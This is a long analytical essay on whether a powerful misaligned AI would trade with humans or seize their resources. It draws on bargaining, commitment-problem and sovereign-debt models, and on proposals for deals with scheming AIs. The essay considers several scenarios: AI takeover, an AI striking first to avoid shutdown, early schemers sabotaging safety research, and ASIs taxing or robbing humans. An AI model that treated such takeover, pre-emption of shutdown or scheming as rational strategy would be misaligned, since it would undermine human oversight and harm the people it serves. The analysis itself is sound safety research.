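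Salib and Goldstein illustrate the point with a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 percent of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives them more than that. The first row of the table shows their example, and the other rows apply the same arithmetic to a stronger AI.

| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed by war | AI's expected share from war | Human shares that both sides prefer to war |
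|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40 to 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8 to 28% |
| 99% | 20% | 79.2% | 0.8 to 20.8% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1 to 2% |

In each row, the range of possible deals is as wide as the share of resources that war would destroy. Barnett's argument therefore holds in every row, but the deals get much worse for humans. Suppose that humans own 30 percent of everything. When the AI has an even chance of winning, they can keep their whole share. When its chance is 90 percent, they have to give up at least 2 of their 30 points. In the last row they have to give up 28, which leaves them close to bare survival.

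Growing AI power works against humans through both q and w. A stronger AI is more likely to win, and it may also win faster, with less damage to the factories and power stations it wants. It may run what it captures better than humans did. Salib and Goldstein agree that cooperation would end if an AI could attack with trivial losses and risk and had no use for human work. They argue that such an AI is very far off. It would need weapons that were cheap, left the world's resources intact, and worked too quickly for humans to destroy anything in response. It would also have to give up its trade with humans, which might be worth more to a more capable AI.

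For a patient AI, whether damage happens once or recurs matters as much as its size. If war destroys 50 points' worth of factories once, avoiding that loss is worth 5 points a round to an AI with a δ of 0.9 but only half a point to one with a δ of 0.99. An AI that plans for centuries would hardly be deterred by a decade of rebuilding. It would care much more about a loss that recurred every year, such as the profit it would have made from trade.

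### The cost of an armed peace

Peace can also consume resources continually. If humans and AIs did not trust each other, humans would have to keep monitoring AIs and maintaining isolated data centres, and AIs would have to keep protecting themselves from humans. War might then use fewer resources in the long run, because the winner could stop maintaining these protections.

*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) models conflict between people in which the parties waste more on conflict when they value the future more. They also waste more when they start with more resources, when those resources can grow faster, and when conflict is more effective. A fast-growing AI economy could therefore make the problem worse, since there would be more to fight over later.

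That model does not let the parties settle. McBride and Skaperdas allow settlement in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2009), as they did in earlier work. They also cite Garfinkel and Skaperdas's *Conflict Without Misperception or Incomplete Information* (2000), whose model produces the same effect over a limited number of periods. This explanation does not require either side to misjudge the other, unlike the common view of why wars start.

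In McBride and Skaperdas's model, two rivals compete for the same prize in every round. They can't sign an enforceable agreement to disarm, so both spend resources on arms in every round, even when they agree to share the prize. Either can instead start a war. War destroys part of that round's prize and eliminates the loser, so the loser can never punish the winner. The winner takes the whole prize in every later round and no longer needs arms.

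Let E be what the two sides together spend on arms in a round, and D the amount that war destroys. A settlement that both prefer to war exists only if

δE/(1 − δ) ≤ D.

The left side of the condition is the discounted cost of all the future arms that a war would make unnecessary. The right side is the damage from the war. As δ approaches 1, the left side grows without limit, so sufficiently patient rivals always fight if E is above zero. Neither rival's chance of winning appears in the condition, because the weaker one can offset its weakness by accepting a smaller share. But when the left side exceeds the right, no division leaves both rivals better off than war.

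Patience has an even stronger effect when the rivals choose how much to spend on arms, because the prize for winning is larger. If war destroys half of one round's prize, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles their spending. McBride and Skaperdas see similar reasoning in the last stage of the Second World War, when the Allies wanted to defeat Germany and Japan so thoroughly that neither could threaten them again.

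They tested the theory on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two students competed for 100 points a round, and each chose either "split" or "flip". If both chose split, each got half the points minus a fee of 30, or 20 points, in every round. If either chose flip, the computer tossed a fair coin. The winner got 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later round, while the other student lost 30 in the first round and got nothing afterwards. With D at 30 and E at 60, the theory predicts that players who care only about their expected points will flip when the chance of another round is above one in three.

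| Chance of another round | Expected points each if both split | Expected points each after a flip | Choices to flip | Matches in which both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

In this experiment, the prospect of further rounds made peace much rarer, the opposite of what Dal Bó found with the same three probabilities. Almost all of the effect came from raising the probability from 0 to 0.5. Above 0.5, the share of flips rose clearly in only one of the three sessions, and McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students may have been wary of the risk. Even so, 39 of the 72 students flipped more often at both higher probabilities than at 0.

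The experiment mainly shows that people will take this gamble when the payoffs favour it. The students chose only once in each match, so they could not build trust by cooperating for a few rounds, and they could not agree to lower the fees. Humans and AIs in a dispute might be able to do both.

McBride and Skaperdas's rivals also produce nothing together, while Salib and Goldstein's traders pay nothing for protection. One calculation can combine the two ideas. Suppose peace in the students' game also created extra points in every round, which a flip would permanently destroy. With 20 extra points, a settlement would be possible up to a δ of about 0.56 instead of 0.33, and with 40, up to about 0.78. With 60, the sum of the two fees, a settlement would be possible at any δ.

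For a very patient AI, peace depends on whether trade with humans is worth more each year than both sides spend guarding against each other. An enforceable agreement to disarm would help by cutting that spending. McBride and Skaperdas expect that parties who value the future more will have more reason to build courts and other institutions that could enforce such an agreement. An AI that later became strong enough to ignore those institutions could still break it.

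## Whether promises survive a shift in power

Humans are still the stronger side, so they could try to settle the terms of peace now. An AI that humans can still switch off might readily promise never to take their property, but it would have to keep that promise once humans could no longer stop it from taking the property. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one party will later have both the power and a reason to break it.

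### Why the declining side may attack first

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states sometimes fight when a settlement would spare both sides the damage. One of his answers is that states hide how strong or determined they are. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when neither side hides anything.

Suppose that humans and an AI compete for a prize worth 1 point in each of two periods. The AI would win a war with probability 0.2 in the first period and 0.9 in the second. Whoever wins a war in the first period keeps the prize in both. Fighting a war in either period reduces humans' payoff by c points, and they value the two periods equally. If there is no war in the first period, the AI will offer humans only what they could expect from fighting in the second, because they would have no reason to refuse.

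| Humans' choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight at once | 0.8 − c | 0.8 | 1.6 − c |
| Wait, with the AI conceding everything at first | 1 | 0.1 − c | 1.1 − c |

Humans do better by half a point if they fight at once than if they wait. The cost of war, c, doesn't affect this gap while it is at most 0.1, because it lowers the value of both options equally. When c is higher, the AI can leave humans with nothing in the second period but not with less than nothing, so waiting is worth 1 point. Humans still attack as long as c is below 0.6.

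Both sides would do better if humans kept 0.8 points in each period and the AI took 0.2. These are the shares they could expect from an early war, but without the losses from fighting. In the second period, however, the AI could demand 0.9 points or more, and humans would have to accept. Humans can foresee this, so they can't rely on the AI's promise to settle for 0.2. The AI need not be lying. Fearon stresses that the distrust comes from the situation, and both sides may understand each other's motives perfectly. An AI that valued keeping its word for its own sake would be an exception, but humans would then be relying on its values rather than its fear of losing future cooperation.

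In this example, humans attack because they fear the peace they would later have to accept, which Fearon says is what a declining side fears. The AI would not need to attack them later, since they would accept almost any terms. Humans might therefore start a war to escape heavy taxation, even if nobody believed that the AI would kill them.

With only two periods, humans attack if the AI's chance of winning will more than double. An AI that already had an even chance would be safe from them. The danger lasts longer when there are more periods to lose. In Fearon's full model, which has no last period, the declining side attacks when

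δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Here p₁ is the rising side's chance of winning now, and p₂ is its chance from the next round on. With the same chances as before and a δ of 0.9, fighting is worth 8 − c points to humans and waiting is worth at most 1.9. They would attack unless the war cost them at least 6.1 rounds' worth of the prize. As δ approaches 1, the right side of the condition approaches zero, so very patient humans would fight over any lasting rise in the AI's power.

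That last result depends on war doing its damage only once. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes instead that war also destroys a fraction of the prize in every later round. If the AI's chance of winning rises by 0.7 in one step, very patient humans attack only if war would permanently destroy less than about 41 percent of the prize. If it rises by 0.1, the limit is about 9 percent.

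Powell shows that an advantage to striking first creates the same problem. A side that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the opponent. Suppose that attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and being attacked first lowers it by 10 points. If war would permanently destroy less than a sixth of the prize, no division of the prize would keep two very patient sides at peace. Humans and an AI might face this problem if whichever side struck first could disable the other's computers.

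History gives the theory some support, but shifts in power rarely seem to cause wars on their own. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He still doubts that Germany's fear alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and he thinks the fear mainly made them more willing to risk a war.

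### What this means for humans and AI

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this theory to AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. It leaves out AIs that are dramatically stronger, because a theory of war explains little about encounters as one-sided as people stepping on ant-hills. The argument therefore concerns the years before AI becomes dominant, when humans would have to make any bargain meant to protect them afterwards.

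Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI's power to grow quickly. More data and computing power improve models fairly predictably. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. And AIs may help build better AIs, so that each improvement speeds up the next.

Speed matters because the AI can compensate humans for a slow decline by giving them more of the prize early on. In Fearon's model, when δ is 0.9 and war reduces humans' payoff by one round's prize, an AI with a 0.2 chance of winning can prevent war this way if its chance rises to no more than about 0.23 in the next round. If it rises further, even the whole current prize is too little. Goldstein therefore proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI.

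He also points out that humans and AIs would probably disagree about things that give power to whoever controls them. An AI that accepts an off switch weakens its position in every later negotiation, as do humans who let an AI improve itself. Each side therefore has to worry about how the other will use even a small concession.

If the dangerous AI does not exist yet, humans can prevent the shift in power without a war by not building it. The developer would lose profits, but nobody would have to bomb a data centre. Prevention would therefore require a much smaller sacrifice than in the examples above, provided that other developers also hold back. An AI already in use is harder to stop, because it might foresee an attempt to shut it down and, as Goldstein warns, strike first.

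Humans may also fail to see the shift coming. Goldstein expects many people to keep thinking of AIs as docile tools and to overrate their own chances in a conflict. Humans who wrongly believed that the AI's chance of winning would stay at 0.2 would have no reason to attack in the first period. Their mistake would preserve peace but leave them with a tenth of the prize or less in the second period.

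### Handing over power gradually

If a sudden shift leads to war, humans could try to transfer power in small steps. Powell describes Fearon's earlier model, in which two sides bargain over territory and each side's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it holds. If a small concession changes those chances only a little, the two sides never fight. The growing side asks for slightly more in every round, and the other would always rather give way than go to war.

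The weaker side can lose everything under this peace. Suppose that an AI starts with 20 percent of all resources and that its chance of winning a war always equals its share. Suppose also that δ is 0.9 and that a war would make humans lose as much as all resources yield in one round. The AI can then take another percentage point in each round without provoking an attack. After 70 rounds it has 90 percent. A war is then worth nothing to humans, so the AI can take the rest at once.

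Gradual transfers stop working if one step makes a large difference. Powell's example is a mountain pass that gives whoever holds it a military advantage. Patient sides may fight over such a pass even though each would prefer some enforceable division. For humans, the equivalent might be the ability to switch an AI off, or control over how it is trained.

The rising side can also give up part of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive to attack them. An AI might similarly agree to run only on a limited number of chips, in data centres that humans guard. In the two-period example, an AI that could limit its later chance of winning to 0.4 would remove the humans' reason to attack and avoid the losses of a war.

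A limit on an AI's chips is one of the few measures that would make a later AI's promises credible to humans, because it restricts what the AI will be *able* to do. Humans would still have to check that the AI had no hidden chips and had not found a way to do more with the permitted ones. The limit would also have to last as long as the peace is meant to, even if lifting it would make many people richer.

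### Deals with today's AIs

Some researchers want to start bargaining with AIs that are too weak to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, concerns AIs that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI could reveal its aims, report security holes and stop sabotaging safety research. In return, the developer would donate to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests.

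The AI might accept because it has few better options. Its developer will soon replace it with a more capable model, which may have quite different goals. The early AI could try to help its successor take over, but it cannot negotiate with a successor that does not exist yet, as it can with humans.

Most of the money would stay invested until humans could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Stastny and colleagues expect future researchers to have better tools for this, including trusted AIs that could examine old records for signs of sabotage. The foundation makes the humans' promise more credible, since the AI has to trust its trustees instead of the company. The delay gives the AI a reason to behave, because it will be paid only if humans are still in control.

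The second effect weakens as the AI gets stronger. Suppose a takeover is worth 1,000 points to an AI, it loses only the deal if it tries and fails, and it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that humans will keep their promise. If its chance of taking over is 1 percent, humans have to promise it more than 20 points. At 10 percent, they have to promise more than 200. At 80 percent, they have to promise more than 1,600, which is more than the takeover itself is worth. A comment on *Being honest with AIs* similarly argues that a company probably could not compensate an AI for giving up an 80 percent chance of taking over the world.

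An AI with modest wants would be easier to satisfy. If it cared mainly about its own well-being, or about a cause such as animal welfare, it might gain little from owning the whole world instead of a small part. Stastny and colleagues think that deals with such AIs could work even if the AIs had a substantial chance of taking over. But humans would have to know that an AI had such modest wants, and an AI has an incentive to misstate what it would accept.

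A deal with one model does not bind the next one either. The successor has made no promise, and may not share the aims that made the deal attractive. The early AI can still help by giving humans evidence that their training methods produce misaligned models. In the example that opens the Redwood Research post, such evidence might have stopped a company from deploying the model that later took over. The deal would then protect humans by preventing the shift in power, rather than by making a powerful AI keep its word.

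### A reputation for honesty

An AI has good reason to doubt offers from humans. Developers control much of what it sees and remembers, and they routinely put it in invented situations to test its behaviour. An offer to pay it for revealing its true aims could easily be another test.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden suggests three remedies. Companies could refuse to run experiments with fake deals. They could choose a string of text, never lie to an AI when that string is present, and block outside users from entering it. They could also promise to compensate any AI that harms its own interests by helping humans, especially if humans had deceived it.

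Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules a company could adopt. An official would review each use of the special text and publish a quarterly report, and employees could report violations without fear of retaliation. The company would also keep the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of every model it had deployed, so it could run the model again and compensate it later.

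Keeping the weights could also give a model that faces replacement something to lose by misbehaving now, because it could expect its developer to revive and pay it later. But the draft's most important promise, to compensate AIs, is weak. The company would *intend* to compensate them if it could do so without significantly harming its other interests, and would not firmly commit until it had worked out the details. It would also check its own compliance.

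All these measures make humans credible to AIs, which is useful while an AI wants something that humans might refuse to hand over, such as money held by the foundation. An AI that could take the money would no longer care whether humans had reliably paid in the past. A reputation for honesty therefore helps humans reach bargains during the transition but gives them little protection afterwards.

*Making deals with early schemers* also recommends paying an AI at once if it can immediately show that it has done what it promised. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* goes further and suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon. If an AI reports a security hole today and receives computing time tomorrow, neither side has to trust the other for long, but humans get only the help they paid for. A promise to respect human property has no completion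 date, so the two sides can't settle it this way.

### Laws made while humans are strong

Fearon's problem arises because no authority above states can enforce their bargains. Humans and AIs might avoid it if they lived under the same courts. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs property and contract rights. Goldstein also suggests making AIs citizens of existing democracies or founding a democratic AI state, because democracies have almost never fought each other. That record is weak evidence about AIs, since humans ran all of those democracies.

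Laws that give AIs rights mainly bind humans, by limiting what owners and governments may do to AIs. Even humans' commitment to those limits is imperfect, because a later government could repeal the laws. Powell gives a similar example of a commitment problem within a country: one Congress cannot bind another. An AI that accepted wages and a vote from one government would have to consider whether the next would take them back. Courts and constitutions can make such a reversal slower and harder, and a long record of respecting AI rights would make it less likely.

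Laws against theft and fraud bind AIs only while someone can enforce them. Once no one can, a signed agreement may offer little protection, as Native American nations found when the United States broke its treaties with them. Passing the laws early still gives humans time to build enforcement that is hard to disable, and lets AIs develop in an economy that depends on those laws. But the laws would restrain a much stronger AI only if it still had something to lose by breaking them.

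## What humans can still withhold: labour, trade and future output

An AI that has nothing to fear from human courts or armies may still want what humans produce. Humans could then discipline it by producing less. Thompson builds three models on this idea, each with an ASI that humans are too weak to sanction. In one, humans can leave for a rival ASI. In another, they live under a single ASI that taxes them. In the third, they can refuse to make anything until the ASI has paid for it.

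### Leaving for a rival

Thompson's flight model has several equally strong ASIs, each controlling its own area. The local ASI wants the zinc that humans produce there. In each round it can buy the zinc, steal all of it, or "skim" it, taking part but leaving enough that humans would rather stay. If it ever steals everything, humans permanently move part of their production to a rival's area. The rival takes zinc too, but less, perhaps because it needs less.

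Humans have a better reason to carry out this threat than they had to impose sanctions in Thompson's earlier game, because people who move from a greedy thief to a milder one gain, whereas imposing sanctions left humans worse off.

Let S be what the ASI gets by taking everything once, T what it gets in each round by skimming, and s what it gets in each round after a theft. These play the roles that d, c and p played in the earlier comparison between taking property and respecting it, so the ASI skims when

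δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The table uses an S of 10 and a T of 6.

| ASI's yield per round after a theft (s) | Smallest δ at which it skims |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 5.9 | 0.98 |
| 6 or more | none below 1 |

As s approaches 6, no amount of patience is enough to keep the ASI cooperative, because it then gets as much from an area that humans have left as from one where they stayed. Thompson assumes that s is below T. Whether that is true depends on how much humans can take with them. Engineers can leave, but they can't take a mine or a field with them, and an ASI with its own robots could go on working it. Flight therefore protects people with rare skills much better than it protects landowners.

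Competition between ASIs should also push T down, since a rival can attract humans by offering to take less. A lower T leaves humans better off as long as the ASI keeps cooperating, but it also makes theft more attractive, so the ASI must be more patient to resist it. With s at 2, an ASI that takes 6 points a round needs a δ of at least 0.5 to refrain from stealing everything. One that takes 4 needs at least 0.75, and one that takes 2.5 needs about 0.94.

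### A ruler without rivals

Humans may be unable to leave one ASI for another, for example because the ASIs collude or one is far stronger than the rest. In Thompson's taxation model, humans have no moves. The ASI can trade, steal everything or tax, and the prospect of losing future output restrains it, since people who have just lost everything have little reason to produce more. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' prosperity because he lives off what they produce.

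The same inequality determines whether the ASI taxes people or steals from them, so the table applies here too. Here s is what the ASI can still extract from people after robbing them. If they then produce little beyond what they need to survive, s might be 2, and an ASI with a δ of 0.5 would tax them instead of stealing. If fear or hunger keeps them working, s might be 5, and the ASI would need a δ of 0.8 to choose taxation.

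Thompson does not derive the tax rate, but it matters a great deal to humans. Suppose each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1 percent of its untaxed level. The ASI then collects the most at a rate of 50 percent. If people worked just as hard when taxed at 90 percent, the ASI would take 90 percent. If they kept working as long as they could eat, it would have no reason to leave them more than food.

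According to Thompson, an ASI might limit its own power, for example by announcing a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because humans who trusted the limit would invest more. It would have to keep to the limit voluntarily, since nobody could enforce it. He also applies the model to slavery, where a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education wherever they raised output by more than they cost. Since the argument works equally well for slaves, it can hardly show that humans would keep their property.

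The ASI never trades in either the flight model or the taxation model. Buying zinc is its worst option because it can take the same zinc without paying. Its patience affects only whether it takes some or all of what humans make. Both models therefore suggest that humans would survive under heavy taxation, or be left with only enough to survive if they need little encouragement to work. A rentier, who has no labour to withhold, would fare even worse in these models.

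### Payment in advance

In Thompson's credit model, the ASI has no long-term interest in humans and only one chance to take anything from them. The model draws on the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Humans move first, and if they produce a large surplus of zinc, the ASI steals it. So they produce only what they need and offer to make more if the ASI pays in advance.

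The ASI can steal what little humans have, ignore them and do something else, or pay them in advance for zinc. Let E be the value of the zinc to the ASI, and I what it would gain by ignoring humans. Because the zinc arrives later, the ASI multiplies its value by a discount factor β, so it pays when β is at least I/E. If E is 6 and I is 3, a β of 0.5 is enough. If I is 5.4, β has to be at least 0.9, and if I is 6, the ASI won't pay however patient it is.

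This is the only one of the three models in which an ASI pays humans anything, but it depends on several further assumptions, one of which is that humans deliver what they are paid for. Thompson argues that they would, because the ASI would otherwise seize what they have left. However, his payoffs leave out the effort people save by breaking their promise. If making the zinc requires effort worth 3 points and they own goods worth only 1 point, they will take the payment and make nothing, so an ASI that foresees this won't pay.

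The model also assumes that the ASI cannot take back its payment or force people to work. The ASI could take back a computer or a solar panel, though not food that people have already eaten. An ASI that stays long enough to collect the zinc could also threaten people who refuse to produce it, and threatening them might take fewer resources than paying them.

Even if all of these assumptions hold, the model protects only humans' future output. Humans keep their stocks small because the ASI would steal anything larger. They could earn a good living this way but couldn't safely save, so the ASI would still fall well short of fully respecting their property. If the ASI prefers to ignore humans, they live at subsistence level, provided that it has no use for their land.

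Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot impose sanctions, they cannot leave, and the ASI is impatient. But all three models of an unpunishable ASI also assume that it does better with human producers than without them. If robots could mine zinc more cheaply than humans, T would no longer exceed s and E would no longer exceed I. Flight, taxation and credit would then all fail to keep the ASI cooperative, however patient it was.

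### Comparative advantage

Thompson expects human output to remain valuable because of comparative advantage, as he explains in a footnote. An ASI might be better than humans at making zinc and still leave the job to them, because it could use its processing power for something more valuable, such as interstellar engineering.

Salib and Goldstein explain comparative advantage with a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

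The same reasoning applies to an AI that is better than humans at everything. Suppose it can either design chips or service computers, and humans can do both jobs, but much more slowly.

| Output in one hour | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs | 100 | 1 |
| Computers serviced | 10 | 1 |

The AI gives up 10 designs for each computer it services, while a human gives up only 1, so both benefit from any price between 1 and 10 designs. If ten computers need servicing and the price is 4 designs each, the AI pays 40 designs and saves an hour, in which it makes 100. The humans work for ten hours and earn 40 designs instead of the 10 they could have made themselves.

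Comparative advantage doesn't determine who gets most of the benefit, according to a discussion of the theory and AI on the economics website Econlib. A price of 1.1 designs would fit the theory as well as a price of 9.9. The theory also compares trading only with leaving each other alone, but the alternative that matters here is killing the other party and taking its land.

Sceptics object that human workers need food, housing and energy, and that an AI able to seize these resources might have a better use for them. The AI would also have to spend time instructing people and checking that they weren't sabotaging its computers. In the example, ten hours of human work free an hour of the AI's time, enough to produce 100 designs, but the resources that sustain the workers during those ten hours might instead be able to run more copies of the AI.

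| Extra AI time the workers' resources could provide | Designs it would produce | AI's gain from keeping the workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 hours | 20 | 80 |
| 0.8 hours | 80 | 20 |
| 2 hours | 200 | −100 |

In the last row, humans still have a comparative advantage in servicing computers, but the AI would do better without the humans. Betty never faces this problem because Alice cannot use Betty's house and groceries to make a copy of herself.

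Salib and Goldstein argue that trade usually becomes more valuable as an AI becomes more capable, because its time is then worth more. This applies to the hour that the workers save, but also to the extra hours that their land and energy could provide. If the AI became able to make 200 designs an hour, it would gain 160 designs by keeping the workers in the first row and lose 200 by keeping those in the last. Faster design makes the gain or loss larger but doesn't turn one into the other. A gain can become a loss if AIs learn to run on less energy, or if they get better at servicing computers faster than they get better at designing chips.

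### Which resource runs short

Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could stop trading with humans if keeping them alive uses resources it needs. Because an AI can copy itself, they expect it to be short of computer chips or energy rather than time. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it will gladly hire people to look after its servers, since people don't need AI chips to live. In return, it can give them things it can easily provide, such as energy or the formula for a vaccine. If it is short of energy, people are using some of the energy it needs, so they write that it has a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

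Some people think that a very powerful AI is more likely to run short of chips than energy, because it could end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. If its goal were to list prime numbers, it would always want more computing, because the list never ends. Trade with humans could therefore continue however intelligent it became.

The weakness of this defence is that an AI short of chips can build more chip factories. These need land, minerals and power, so given enough time to build, the shortage of chips becomes a shortage of things that humans use too. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) makes a similar distinction between what an economy can reproduce, including computers, robots and power plants, and what is in fixed supply, such as minerals. In its model with scarce minerals, wages always fall to the return on capital within a finite time, so that workers earn no more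 than the machines that can replace them.

Salib and Goldstein give other reasons to think human work will stay useful. Humans may remain better than AIs at some jobs outright, for instance where training data is hard to get or where a robot's grip is too clumsy. They mention folding laundry, but expect AIs to catch up on many physical tasks soon. More speculatively, AIs trained on human writing might come to prefer human work for its own sake. An AI might also buy resources from people whose labour it did not want, though only until it had bought everything it could use better than they could. These reasons make it plausible that trade will continue for some time after AIs overtake humans at most work, but they do not show that it will last as long as the AIs do.

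### Wages when computers can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages if artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do all valuable work and computing power kept growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. An economy needs more and more bottleneck work to keep growing, and his examples include producing energy and food, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it.

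In the model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, although some people may do it alongside them. Restrepo attributes this to the limited number of humans. If only humans produced food or energy, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, so an economy with ever more computing power would do better to use some of it for that work. AIs therefore don't leave any bottleneck work entirely to humans, although comparative advantage might seem to imply that they would specialise in other jobs.

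In Restrepo's model, wages do not fall to zero. If it takes $200 worth of computing a day to replace a nurse, a nurse can earn up to $200 a day, because that is what the hospital saves by employing one. People on average earn more than they did before AGI, but their wages stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of total income approaches zero. Restrepo illustrates this shrinking share with estimates of computing power. All human brains combined still perform at least thousands of times as many calculations per second as all the world's computers. If computing reached the highest level he cites, the brains of today's population would account for less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

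If everyone stopped working, then, the AI economy would lose only the computing power needed to replace them. Workers' small share of output would not by itself make robbing them worthwhile, because an AI would compare what they produce with what it could seize. A workforce that produced only a millionth of all output might still produce more than its land and energy were worth to the AI. But wages in the model stop growing while the economy keeps expanding, so the value of scarce land would probably overtake them. Restrepo's result also takes the number of workers as given and assumes that markets pay everyone what they add to output. It describes what humans could earn if AIs respected their rights, but does not explain why AIs would respect them.

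Fortune (2026) reported the paper as good news for jobs, since most human work may be too unimportant for anyone to bother automating. But work that unimportant gives humans little bargaining power, because an AI would lose little if they went on strike.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges the premise that computers can do everything. Moravec's paradox is that machines are often bad at physical tasks that people find easy. If at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate, human labour stays necessary however much computing power there is. If computing power is limited, human labour also stays necessary when automating such a task would take too much of it.

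That would give humans considerable leverage, because the AI economy could not keep growing without them. But the leverage would belong to the people who could do the task, and an AI might need only a few million of them. They would also have to refuse together. If they competed for the work, they would bid down its price, and the AI could deal with them one at a time.

### Why people don't trade with ants

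People who doubt that AI will trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal treatment of this comparison, since even an AI far more capable than humans has better uses for some of its time.

Katja Grace (2023), writing on the AI Impacts blog, thinks the comparison with ants is mistaken about why humans don't trade with them. Ants could clean pipes, look for leaks inside walls or chase other insects off crops, and people could take little of this work by force. Humans don't hire ants, she argues, because they can't tell ants what they want or promise to pay for it. AIs will be able to talk to humans, so they won't face this obstacle.

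Grace estimates the cost of having ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she allows $5 to attract them away from foraging. Human cleaners cost about $35 an hour. She concludes that the ants would probably be cheaper.

Her figures also show that the advantage could be small. Five dollars buys almost nine minutes of human cleaning, which might be enough for a small floor. She puts the crumbs at about 50 grams a day, so the ants would eat 40 times the weight of what they removed. Even if they could communicate perfectly with humans, a cheap cleaning robot could replace them. Grace does say that sweeping floors is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage over humans, and the case for hiring them to clean the insides of pipes is stronger.

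Critics reply that ants, besides lacking language, could not understand most instructions or remember an agreement, and that an AI might find humans just as limited. Communication doesn't guarantee trade either. People can communicate with dogs and horses and reward them for good work, but they own these animals, breed them to be useful and kill the dangerous ones. Slave-owners could talk to the people they enslaved and still did not pay them. Grace explains well why trade with ants is impossible, but the stronger side may still prefer ownership where trade is possible.

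She concedes that AIs will probably, at some point, be able to do everything humans do, and that humans will then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. But this might happen well after AI becomes very powerful, and humans could have niche uses in the meantime. She adds that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. If people could talk to ants, they might offer the ants a plate of honey to leave the house.

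An offer like this would be worth very little to humans. If an AI would lose 5 points by driving people off their land, it would offer them at most 5 points to leave, even if the land was worth 1,000 to them. Both sides would be better off than if the AI had used force, but the people would still lose their land.

### When the excluded party can provide for itself

Economists have studied a similar problem with governments that borrow abroad. Lenders usually cannot seize a country, so one explanation for why governments repay is that they want to be able to borrow again. But Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, show that under fairly general conditions a reputation for repayment cannot support lending to small countries, which has to rest on direct sanctions.

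To see why, imagine a country that alternates between good years, when it earns 120 points, and bad years, when it earns 80. It borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 22 in the next good year, at 10 percent interest. One good year, it refuses to repay, and nobody ever lends to it again. It can now deposit about 18 points abroad at the same interest rate and withdraw 20 in the next bad year.

| | Spending in good years | Spending in bad years |
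|---|---|---|
| Borrows and repays | 98 | 100 |
| Defaults, then saves | about 102 | 100 |

The country is as well protected against bad years as before, and it has almost 4 more points to spend in every good year. Being unable to borrow does not hurt it, because the money it kept by defaulting lets it do without loans. Lenders who foresee this will not lend to it.

The effect of a human boycott depends on whether the AI can replace what humans withhold, and theft may give it the means to do so. If an AI seized factories and built robots in them, it would no longer need the workers who then refused to deal with it. Even a complete and permanent boycott might then have no effect.

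The comparison has limits. A country can save money for a bad year, but an AI can't store up human labour. A boycott would therefore hurt the AI as long as it needed something that only living people could do. Theft would also have to leave it with the right machines, and building replacements might take years. During that time, humans would have leverage and a good reason to stop the AI from building the replacements.

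Thompson considers an ASI that is already self-sufficient and harms humans only through side effects such as pollution. He suggests that humans could bribe it to do less damage, and that the worse the damage, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But worse damage would not give them anything to pay with, and it is hard to see what they could offer an ASI that needs nothing from them.

Bulow and Rogoff's result also has exceptions. According to Cole and Kehoe's *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships* (1996), it holds only if the government has just one debt relationship and can earn the market rate of return on savings abroad whatever it has done in the past. If foreign banks confiscated a defaulter's deposits, for example, the country in the table could not save for its bad years and might prefer to repay.

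In *Models of Sovereign Debt* (Cole and Kehoe, 1997), a government that proves untrustworthy in one relationship looks untrustworthy in all of them, so default damages more than its reputation as a borrower. This can support large debts. Similarly, an AI that no longer needed humans might still hesitate to rob them if it needed someone else's trust. Other AIs are the obvious candidates, but they would have to see the theft of human property as a sign that their own was at risk.

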